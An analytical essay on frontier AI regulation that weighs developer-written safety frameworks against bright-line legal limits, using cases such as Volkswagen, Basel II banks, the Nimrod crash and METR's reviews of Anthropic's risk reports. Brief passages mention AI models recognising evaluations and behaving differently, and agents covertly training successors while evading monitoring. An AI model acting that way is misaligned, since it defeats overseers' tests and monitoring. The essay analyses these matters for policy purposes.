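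US food inspectors have the power to check more than paperwork. Coglianese and Lazer note that meat inspectors can take samples and make their own measurements, and that a plant breaks the rule if its plan is inadequate. But when Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, examined government oversight of HACCP, the hazard-planning system for food, in 2001 and 2002, it found that inspectors reviewed only paperwork on about half of their visits to fish plants. Most plants' plans still did not comply after three years.

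The 2002 meat and poultry audit found that the Agriculture Department did not expect its ordinary inspectors to judge whether a plan was scientifically sound. The department sent specialists to do this, and they found numerous flaws, but at their pace they would need several years to reach every plant. Many of the plants with flawed plans probably lacked expertise and were not cheating, but an inspector who could not judge the science would have had trouble telling the difference.

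A large company with expert help can also miss the hazard that matters. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently finished the ageing fleet's safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), concluded that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

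BAE left over 40% of the hazards it identified on the Nimrod open and over 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence when it handed over the work. BAE also rated the relevant fire hazard as improbable. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the safety case without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe that will see a safety case as paperwork and have little reason to search hard for new dangers.

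### Models that give a convenient answer

Banking offers a better test of whether firms skew their own risk estimates, because the estimates are numbers that can be checked against what later happens. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, a bank may use its own model to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting. A formula then uses that estimate to set the minimum capital, mostly shareholders' money, that the bank must have available to absorb losses.

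Under the standard assumptions for corporate loans, a bank must hold capital equal to about 8.4% of a loan with a 1.5% yearly chance of default, but only 7.4% if the chance is 1%. On €1 billion of such loans, a model that estimates 1% instead of 1.5% reduces the capital the bank must hold by about €10 million.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines how German banks used this freedom. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so loans under the banks' own models could be compared with loans still under the old fixed charges. The models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than the others, yet had lower capital charges. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky. Banks with more to gain understated the risk by more.

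Supervisors had to approve these models before banks could use them, so approval in advance did not solve the problem. Part of the reason may be that a firm can get a biased result without using a biased method. Suppose it has several equally reasonable methods, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution around the truth with standard deviation σ. If it always reports the lowest estimate, it will understate the risk on average by

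- 0.56σ with two methods;
- 1.16σ with five;
- 1.54σ with ten.

A reviewer who asks only whether the chosen method is reasonable would approve it every time. The bias shows up when someone compares many predictions with outcomes, as Behn and colleagues did with loan defaults. No record of predictions and outcomes exists for AI catastrophes, so a regulator would have to look at the methods the developer rejected.

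### Sincere paperwork that changes nothing

People may follow their own organisation's rules more willingly than a government's, which Coglianese and Lazer list among the potential advantages of process-based rules. This seems to depend on whether the people doing the work regard the rules as theirs.

For *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) interviewed people in the Australian mining industry. They found that some companies' head offices had adopted elaborate safety systems in good faith, but their mines differed greatly in how far they put them into practice. Distrust between workers and managers explained much of the difference. At mines with a history of conflict, people could complete the required forms while carrying on much as before. The interviews can't establish how common this is, but they help explain how one corporate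 system can produce different results at different sites.

Paper compliance doesn't require deception. A finished document satisfies head office, the auditor and the regulator, while changing how people work is slower and harder for outsiders to see. Larger fines might not help, because a company can respond to the threat by producing more documents. AI developers are younger and smaller than mining companies, but they too have specialists who write safety policies for researchers and engineers to follow.

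### What developers' safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of AI developers' safety frameworks. It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion its framework did not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

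Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. This is the worst result for defenders of process-based rules, because their best argument is that a developer can search for dangers that no lawmaker has thought of. An early version of OpenAI's framework had a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk, but the version that SaferAI assessed did not.

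Other gaps would make it hard for an outsider to show that a company had broken its commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that others could verify. Most used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development. All twelve scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report without interference, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic promised roughly yearly outside reviews, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not of "substantive outcomes".

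The companies did better at specifying who decides whether a model may go ahead and on what basis, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Stelling and colleagues also calculate that a company adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This makes it harder to argue that stronger commitments are impractical, although some of the best ones came from companies that do not build the most capable models and so may never have to honour them.

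A low score does not prove that a company is careless, because SaferAI chose a demanding benchmark and assessed only the text of the frameworks. A developer might do much more or much less than it publicly promises. xAI, for example, had committed to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's testing. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. A company could raise its score just by writing a longer document, so the scores could encourage paper compliance.

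SB 53 may give companies a reason to make vague promises, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework but not for having a weak one. In December 2025, Anthropic published a legal compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues assessed the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. If other developers also write separate compliance frameworks, California may end up enforcing the narrower of two sets of promises.

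### Commitments that developers have rewritten

xAI was one of two companies that changed their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them. In February 2025, it published a draft in which it committed to outside testing of its safeguards. In the final version, published in August, xAI said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

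Google DeepMind previously defined one danger level as AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Its revised framework refers only to "historical rates". An outsider could have tried to check the earlier threshold against evidence of a doubling, but the new one offers much less to check. The revision also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it, and replaces three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function".

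Stelling and colleagues note that a company might make such changes because it found that a threshold was badly designed, or might simplify a public document while improving its internal practice. But neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether they reflected learning or backsliding.

Anthropic explained at length the changes to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which used to say that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that language and the pause it implied. Williams and Freund's commentary for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, says the company also turned a security standard designed to stop theft by hostile states into an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards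 and promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is plausible, though it is also what a company under commercial pressure would say. But it is an odd reason to leave decisions to developers, because it implies that competition may prevent even a developer that wants to be careful from being careful. The policy suggests that third parties should probably decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

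Anthropic's other reason was that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This resembles the earlier problem of a developer that loses money by testing properly. Anthropic responded by making the consequences of crossing a threshold milder. That should make its reports more candid, but each report will restrain the company less.

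Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive after studying it closely, in particular because they think the risk reports and the list of goals make Anthropic more transparent. They worried less than others about the loss of the commitment to pause, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy had a clause letting the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The company revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. A fast-moving technology requires some of this revision, but an auditor checking compliance for the year would have had to work with at least five versions.

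### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports since the policy changed. The February report concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. The survey of 16 staff on which Anthropic relied was too small and poorly framed, and its summary counted one missing answer as a negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported the company's conclusion.

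Nothing suggests that Anthropic miscounted deliberately. But the mistake supported the conclusion the company wanted, and companies tend to check such mistakes less carefully than mistakes that hurt their case.

The August report raised the more serious question of whether its wording told readers enough. By then, Anthropic's policy set a threshold for AI-driven research at double the earlier rate of progress. The public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". METR's November review found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

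Anthropic's published figure, just under a threshold, resembles the Gujarat auditors' readings just under the legal limit. The comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic published one such figure, too few to show a pattern like the auditors' many readings. The company's private estimate was in fact slightly below two. But the public version left out the company's view that the true figure might plausibly exceed two, which was the most important part for a reader interested in the threshold.

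The same case shows how much room a developer has to choose a convenient method without falsifying anything. In its main analysis, METR used an index that combines many benchmark scores and found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, it got answers between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A developer could therefore report almost no acceleration or nearly a threefold one, depending on which assumption it chose. An outside reviewer with the underlying data can show the whole range, although Anthropic's redactions limited how much of its evidence METR could publish.

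The terms of these reviews have varied. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed a different part of the August report for METR (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They saw only the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions after its feedback. For the November review, METR had much more access and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Those terms were better, but both arrangements depended on the company's goodwill.

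### Outcome rules are open to gaming too

Defenders of process-based rules can fairly reply that firms also cheat on rules with fixed limits. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

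Regulators missed Volkswagen's emissions cheating for years. The first strong evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who put portable equipment in a few cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The fixed emissions limit still mattered, because the road tests showed that the cars plainly exceeded it. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. In the dispute over whether OpenAI had broken SB 53, by contrast, the two sides could not agree on what OpenAI's framework required.

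AI models may game tests without anyone at the company intending it, since some can recognise an evaluation and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. A legal limit on capabilities would depend on such tests, as does a developer's own risk assessment, so the problem weakens both fixed limits and process-based rules. It may be worse for a fixed limit if the regulator always uses the same published test.

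Published plans also give critics something to check. The day after METR's November findings, Cotra (2026) compared them with Anthropic's policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Outside pressure may have had little influence on that filing, but nobody could have argued over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold if the policy had referred only to "historical rates".

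Reports can also reveal failures that outsiders would probably never have found. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in the August report that it had run exchanges with contractors for eleven months without a safeguard against help with biological weapons. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* on the blog thezvi that the company had volunteered a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. The praise was conditional on Anthropic "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers could not check.

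This is an advantage over a rule that only sets a limit, because such a rule gives a firm no reason to publish anything about failures that don't exceed the limit. But those eleven months also show that a safeguard can stay off for a long time, even at a company with one of the most detailed frameworks in the industry.

### Remedies with evidence behind them

The best evidence supports changing who chooses and pays the auditor, together with random checks of the auditor's work. Frequent inspection alone has much weaker support. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the rate of inspections at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly. According to the paper, the regulator was already good at finding the worst polluters, so the extra random visits mostly went to plants with smaller violations.

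Comparing predictions with outcomes works well at exposing risk models that favor the firm, as the German study showed, but it requires frequent events. For AI, these could include attackers getting past a model's safeguards. A regulator might ask a developer to predict, before release, how often this will happen in the first three months, and then compare the prediction with what testers and users find. If the developer's predictions were repeatedly too low, the regulator would have reason to doubt its other estimates, including those that nobody can check.

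The way Volkswagen was caught supports testing products under conditions the manufacturer does not control. For AI, this would mean using tests the developer has not seen and checking samples of real use as well as staged questions. But one success is limited evidence, and researchers can rent a car much more easily than they can get access to an unreleased model.

The evidence for publication is a handful of cases like Cotra's. Requiring developers to explain every change to a framework would be a small burden, and SB 53 already requires this for material changes. It would probably deter some unexplained retreats, but a company could still weaken its framework and give a persuasive explanation. Hardly any remedies have been tested for paper compliance by firms acting in good faith. Haddon-Cave recommended short safety cases that the people who operate the equipment help to write and then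 use. That fits what went wrong with the Nimrod, but nobody has tested it as Duflo and colleagues tested auditors' pay.

Applying the Gujarat reforms to frontier AI would be cheap, requiring only a levy on about eight developers and an agency to assign the evaluators. Illinois instead lets developers choose their own auditors. The random checks would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, where a second team only had to visit the same chimney. A second AI evaluator would need access to the same models, internal data and staff interviews as the first, and a legal right to report its findings without the developer's permission.

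## The case for bright-line limits from the same premises

Supporters of bright-line limits accept the same premises about hazards, rarity and expertise, but they think each one is a reason to take some decisions away from developers. Independent auditors and random checks can make a developer's process easier to trust, but these supporters would rather the regulator did not have to trust developers as much.

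### Why the same facts can favour limits

When nobody understands a hazard well, leaving the decision to the developer adds the developer's bias but little knowledge, as in the earlier delegation example. Some unacceptable behaviour is also easier to identify than the rest, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in an essay that a blogger reposted with comments as *Red Lines* (2025). Russell agrees with many defenders of process-based rules that "safety" and "harm" are too vague to regulate, because the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is fuzzy and depends on context. But he argues that some classes of behaviour are "obviously unacceptable", and that a government can forbid those without deciding exactly where the boundary lies.

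A list of forbidden behaviours cannot cover a hazard that nobody has thought of. A cruder limit, such as a cap on training compute, might cover it by holding back models with unlisted dangers, though it would also hold back many harmless ones. The limits that are easiest to justify therefore protect least against surprises, which leaves critics with an awkward choice.

When catastrophes are rare, it is harder to correct a bad process by learning from its failures. A juice maker whose plan misses a microbe will probably make people ill eventually, and the outbreak may show where the plan was wrong. An AI developer with an equally bad plan may get no such correction before the first catastrophe. A limit that is too loose has the same problem. If a limit is too strict, however, developers have a strong incentive to complain and produce evidence, so the mistake is more likely to be noticed. Some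 of the loss still stays hidden, because nobody can identify the medicine that an unbuilt model would have helped discover.

Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who argued in 2023 that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and that companies should define "reasonable boundaries" themselves. According to the article, governments made the mistake of leaving this to companies with social media platforms. Critics can add that an official who knows too little to write good rules may also know too little to recognise a bad safety plan, but may still be able to see whether a company has crossed a bright line.

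### Schauer on rules and distrust

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) explains why people might want a rule that is sometimes wrong. He describes a rule as a generalisation that people must follow even where it does not serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless 17-year-olds drive. A police officer told only to "ensure safe driving" could avoid both errors but would make others, possibly more. Schauer argues that if following the rule produces six mistakes in a thousand cases and using judgement produces ten, the rule is better even though some of its mistakes are predictable.

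Some regulatory mistakes in frontier AI are far more serious than others, so counting them is not enough. Suppose developers propose 1,000 releases, 20 of them dangerous. A regulator that reviews each developer's process stops 60% of the dangerous releases and wrongly blocks 2% of the safe ones. A crude limit stops 90% of the dangerous releases but blocks 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous releases allowed | Safe releases blocked |
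|---|---|---|
| Process review | 8 | about 20 |
| Crude limit | 2 | 98 |

The limit makes more than three times as many mistakes. It stops six more dangerous releases but also blocks about 78 more safe ones, so it is still better if allowing a dangerous release is more than about 13 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If only one release in 1,000 were dangerous, that threshold would rise to about 266 times. Rarity therefore weakens the case for crude limits in one respect, because nearly everything they block is safe. A catastrophe could easily be more than 266 times as bad as blocking a safe release, but an ordinary accident might not be.

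Schauer also explains how two reasonable parties can disagree about whether to obey a rule. A developer may sincerely conclude, after weighing everything, that crossing a limit would be best. The regulator may be equally right to forbid it, because it expects developers who reach that conclusion to be wrong too often. Schauer calls this the "asymmetry of authority". One can therefore argue for limits without accusing developers of bad faith.

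The regulator still has to make developers obey. Schauer considers punishing a breach very severely if it turns out badly, and otherwise not at all. This would work poorly for frontier AI. If one breach in 1,000 led to a catastrophe and crossing the line earned a developer $1 billion, the fine would have to exceed $1 trillion to deter it, more than most companies could pay. The alternative is to punish every breach, including those that did no harm or even a lot of good. Schauer expects most societies to find that difficult, and a government might well hesitate to fine a company whose forbidden model had just helped to cure a disease.

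### Who may choose the threshold

Schauer writes that if an institution may set a rule aside whenever doing so serves the rule's purpose, "the rule is not a rule at all for that institution". The same applies to a safety threshold that a developer can rewrite. Schauer also separates the question of who would make fewer mistakes from that of who has the authority to decide. The current US Congress might be able to improve the Constitution by rewriting it, but that would not mean Congress should have the power to do so.

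Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a similar objection to AI developers, drawing on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure risk, and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in routine life. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers have taken over both jobs. The developers' frameworks include aims such as avoiding "large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or attaching a number to it.

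They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on thresholds, which they admit could take years or decades. A developer would then have to show that its system met the threshold in a particular use. This combines a limit set from outside with a good deal of internal analysis. Where failures are rare, it would be very hard to show that a system met a numerical limit.

Khlaaf and Myers West are unlikely allies for people who want to pause AI development. They write mainly about military and other safety-critical uses, and regard claims of "existential" risk as speculative. They also blame organisations focused on AI safety for helping to replace established engineering standards with vaguer ones. But their argument about authority doesn't depend on these views, and it would still apply if developers were both well informed and careful.

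### Whether judging a process is easier than writing a limit

The main disagreement is over whether regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues assume they can (assumption F in their list), and argue that regulators have some of the necessary expertise or soon will, and can ask independent specialists for help with the rest.

Assumption F is plausible, since people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have written. But it compares judging practices with prescribing them, and a bright-line limit need not prescribe any practice. A regulator might not know how a developer should test its models and still be able to see that the developer had exceeded a cap on training compute. So even if the assumption is true, it does not show that process-based rules are better than limits. That conclusion would follow only if judging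 the process were easier than writing the limit and checking whether anyone had crossed it.

Suppose the government worries that AI agents inside a developer could start training a more capable successor without anyone noticing. A process-based rule would require the developer to analyse and control this danger. To judge whether the developer had done this, the regulator would have to know whether its monitoring could catch an agent that was hiding its activity. This takes rare skill, of the kind METR used to find flaws in Anthropic's monitoring.

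The government could instead forbid any training run above a certain size unless a named employee had approved it. The limit would be imperfect, since a developer could split one run into several or approve everything without looking. Still, an inspector could check compliance by comparing the approvals with the data centre's usage records. That would take some technical knowledge, but much less than judging the process by testing the monitoring.

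In the other case, the government forbids the release of any model that could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. This rule takes one sentence to write, but to check compliance the regulator needs biologists, people skilled at drawing out a model's abilities, probably a trial with human participants, and a decision about what counts as meaningful help. An ordinary auditor could more easily find serious faults in the developer's process. The company might have released the model before its test results arrived, or given nobody outside the product team the power to stop the release. The auditors at Texas City likewise noticed that relief-valve calculations were missing without doing the calculations themselves.

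However, the auditor's advantage in the second case is limited. If the company had completed all its tests on time, someone would still have to decide whether they were good enough, and the regulator would need the same biologists to do that. Assumption F is most convincing when work is missing or careless, and much less so when the work looks complete but overlooks the important hazard, as the Nimrod safety case did.

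### Putting the burden of proof on developers

In a statement on US senator Chuck Schumer's website, Russell proposes making the regulator's task easier by requiring developers to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe. The essay in *Red Lines* adds that developers should be able to support their claims with formal arguments. Governments would choose the forbidden behaviours, and each developer would have to show that its system will not engage in them.

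If developers could supply such proofs, assumption F would hold very well, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. The regulator would still need to be sure that the proof described the real system and the right behaviour. But developers cannot yet prove how a frontier model will behave, so applying Russell's standard strictly today would probably keep frontier models off the market. If the regulator accepted test results and arguments instead of proof, it would again have to judge how good they were.

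The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. When nobody can show whether a model is dangerous, the developer can go ahead if the regulator has to prove danger, but must wait if the developer has to prove safety. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends partly on what people can learn in the meantime.

### Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem for projects that destroy a natural area. A government that builds now cannot undo the damage if it later turns out to be serious, whereas a government that waits can still build. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the reasoning in two periods. Let b be the benefit of going ahead in the first period. In the second period, the project brings a gain G with probability p, or a loss L with probability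 1 − p. The expected value of going ahead now is

b + pG − (1 − p)L

If the truth will be known by the second period, a government that waits can go ahead only if the news is good, so waiting is worth pG. It should wait whenever

b < (1 − p)L

Suppose an AI project would earn $10 billion in the first period. Later there is a 90% chance of a $100 billion gain and a 10% chance of a $300 billion loss. Going ahead now is worth 10 + 90 − 30, or $70 billion. Waiting is worth $90 billion, because the government can learn which outcome to expect and go ahead only if it is the gain. A government that ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at only $60 billion, the expected value of the later gain and loss, and would go ahead now. Economists call the $30 billion difference between the two values of waiting quasi-option value.

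Waiting costs only the first $10 billion and preserves the later gain, so the size of that gain does not affect the choice. But a developer that could pay at most $50 billion of the loss would go ahead, because its expected cost would be $5 billion, less than the $10 billion it would gain now.

Irreversibility does not always justify waiting. If the first-period benefit were $40 billion, the government should go ahead despite the risk. The result also assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger if people can learn only by building. An oil company may have to drill to find out how much oil is there, but biologists can study the medicinal value of plants without cutting down the forest.

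Frontier AI has elements of both. Researchers can improve tests and study how existing models work without training larger ones, but some dangerous abilities may appear only in models nobody has built yet. Even then, researchers might learn nearly as much from one closely guarded model as from a general release.

These points matter for proposals to slow or stop development. In 2023, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More recent proposals include Dario Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement and the cap on research computing in California's SB 27. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports such measures best when researchers have a plan for using the extra time. If nobody learned anything during a six-month pause, the government would face the same choice at the end.

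### When worst-case reasoning is justified

The two-period example uses probabilities that nobody has for AI. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses what regulators should do when they can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. One answer is to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or being shot, while option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, most people would choose B.

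Sunstein takes three conditions for using maximin from John Rawls: the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept some possible outcomes of the alternatives. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any imaginable disaster could justify any ban.

Frontier AI arguably meets the conditions on probabilities and very bad outcomes. The condition on gains is harder to meet, and whether AI meets it probably depends on the limit. Most people would lose little if a public chatbot could not explain how to make a nerve agent. They might lose a great deal if governments banned all more capable models, including those that could help develop medicines. Maximin therefore supports a narrow prohibition better than a broad one, although the broad one would cover more unknown hazards.

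Sunstein's earlier essay *Maximin* concludes that the maximin rule usually makes regulatory policy worse, and warns that a ban may rule out "miracles", outcomes as good as the worst case is bad. Removing one worst case can also create another. For example, a ban on AI research could leave a country less able to defend itself against AI-assisted cyberattacks from abroad.

Regulators can sometimes avoid maximin even without exact probabilities. Sunstein notes that they should adopt a rule that costs $100 million if its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, whatever the odds within that range. A cheap and narrow limit on frontier AI might pass this test. A general pause probably couldn't, because both its costs and its benefits could be enormous.

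### Objections to limits

Writing a limit sometimes takes much less knowledge than running a safe AI company, though defenders of process-based rules can object that it still takes some. In the earlier delegation example, even a badly placed cap often did better than no cap, provided the regulator could measure development. Measurement is the larger difficulty, because a limit on something only weakly correlated with danger may stop harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

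A regulator could also put the limit in the wrong place. If it is too loose, developers may treat everything below it as officially safe. Supporters of limits would rather start strict and relax them as evidence accumulates. This approach fits Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, but the OECD points out that a policy's costs may also be irreversible, for example when it requires equipment that has only one use. Strict limits can do lasting damage too, because a research team that breaks up during a long ban may not come back together.

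Limits will also forbid some safe and useful work. A model capable enough in toxicology to be dangerous may also help doctors treat poisoning. Brookings warns that uniform rules would regulate some uses too much and others too little, since AI in a video game and AI that could threaten critical infrastructure need different treatment. A government could license exceptions for trusted laboratories, but officials would then have to judge applicants' safety plans, which is the work that limits were supposed to spare them. Licences also tend to protect their holders from new competitors.

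The last objection is that development may move elsewhere. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) distinguishes the domestic use of AI, which governments can largely regulate, from development at the global frontier, where the usual approaches work less well. Companies have threatened to leave. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI law. But withdrawing a product is much easier than moving researchers and data centres.

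If work moves abroad, a limit can increase the danger. Suppose the limit stops a project with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and there is a 50% chance that a less careful company abroad builds the same thing instead, at a risk of 3%. The expected risk rises from 1% to 1.5%. This counts against the limit only if the foreign company would not have built it anyway.

The Trajectory's podcast interview *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI* compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Russell wants governments to agree on enforceable red lines, and suggests they begin by agreeing on principles before they attempt anything harder. If countries reached such an agreement and could verify compliance, the objection about relocation would be much weaker. Until then, relocation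 is a serious problem for any country with only a small share of frontier development.

### When each inference holds

Rare catastrophes and regulators' knowledge gaps support process-based rules only if developers know, or can find out, considerably more about a hazard than the regulator. Outsiders must also be able to tell good analysis from bad, and penalties or the developer's own interests must be strong enough to make it act on what it finds. If outsiders cannot judge the analysis, the developer's greater knowledge is a weak reason to rely on it.

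The premises support bright-line limits only if there is a measure that inspectors can observe without relying on the developer's judgement and that is closely enough connected to the danger. The harm the limit prevents must also outweigh the useful work it blocks and any danger it moves abroad. Without such a measure, a regulator that struggles to judge a developer's process will also struggle to enforce a limit.

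Some hazards may meet neither set of conditions because nobody understands them well enough to analyse or measure them. That would leave only a broad limit, such as a compute cap, or a delay while researchers learn more. The shared premises are not enough to decide whether either is justified. That depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how much society would lose by waiting and how much anyone could learn in the meantime.

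## Whether catastrophic AI outcomes can be written as enforceable red lines

Most proposed red lines for AI describe outcomes that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as a system attacking a power grid or helping someone make a plague. Far fewer set a condition that an inspector could check on a particular day and a judge could later confirm.

### Five tests for a usable line

A red line is usable if it meets five conditions:

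- two competent inspectors, working separately, would agree on whether a developer had crossed it;
- the crossing shows before the harm does;
- an investigator can trace the crossing to a party that the law can reach;
- little safe activity falls on the forbidden side;
- somebody can act in time.

The last condition depends on three lengths of time. If d is the time it takes to detect a crossing, r the time it takes to respond, and h the time between the crossing and the harm, the line works only when

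d + r < h

A law that only prohibited developers from causing a catastrophe would be fairly clear, since the figures in SB 53 already determine most of what would count as one. But breaking the law and causing the harm would be the same event, so inspectors would have no time to intervene between them.

A red line meant to prevent a catastrophe has to forbid some earlier sign of danger. Choosing an earlier sign leaves more time to act, but it usually also forbids more safe work.

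### What a line can limit

A red line can limit how people use AI, how models behave, what models are capable of, or what goes into building them. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses. A statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Beijing in March 2024 covers behaviour and capabilities. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from September 2026, would mainly ban capabilities. California's SB 27 would limit the computing power that goes into building models.

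The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves the choice between these approaches, and the wording of the red lines, to governments. It asks them to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people backed the call at its launch in September 2025.

The table gives rough verdicts on five candidates.

| Candidate | Would inspectors agree? | Does it show before the harm? | Can someone trace it? | Is little safe activity inside? | Is there time to act? |
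|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause no catastrophe | Mostly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| No untargeted scraping of faces (EU) | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Usually |
| No break-ins by a developer's AI | Yes | Often | Mostly | Yes | Doubtful |
| No AI that can automate AI research (US bill) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Cap on the share of computing power for self-improvement (SB 27) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably |

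### Banned uses

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans eight practices, and authorities can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for engaging in one. One ban covers building facial-recognition databases through "the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". Inspectors who could see the database and the software that filled it would usually agree on whether this had happened. The scraping also takes place before anyone can misuse the pictures, and few legitimate businesses need to do it.

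Punishing an offender can still be hard. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority used an older privacy law to fine Clearview AI, a US company, €30.5 million over a database of this kind. Clearview had no office in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

The Act's ban on manipulation is much vaguer. It covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether a technique was purposeful, how much it distorted behaviour and how likely it was to cause harm. The European Commission's guidelines on the banned practices are well over 100 pages long.

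None of the eight bans targets catastrophes as large as those SB 53 covers. Use bans work best when the user is an organisation that regulators can find and penalise. Someone who uses a model to make a nerve agent is already committing a serious crime, so another ban on that use would add little. To prevent that use, the law has to apply to the model's developer.

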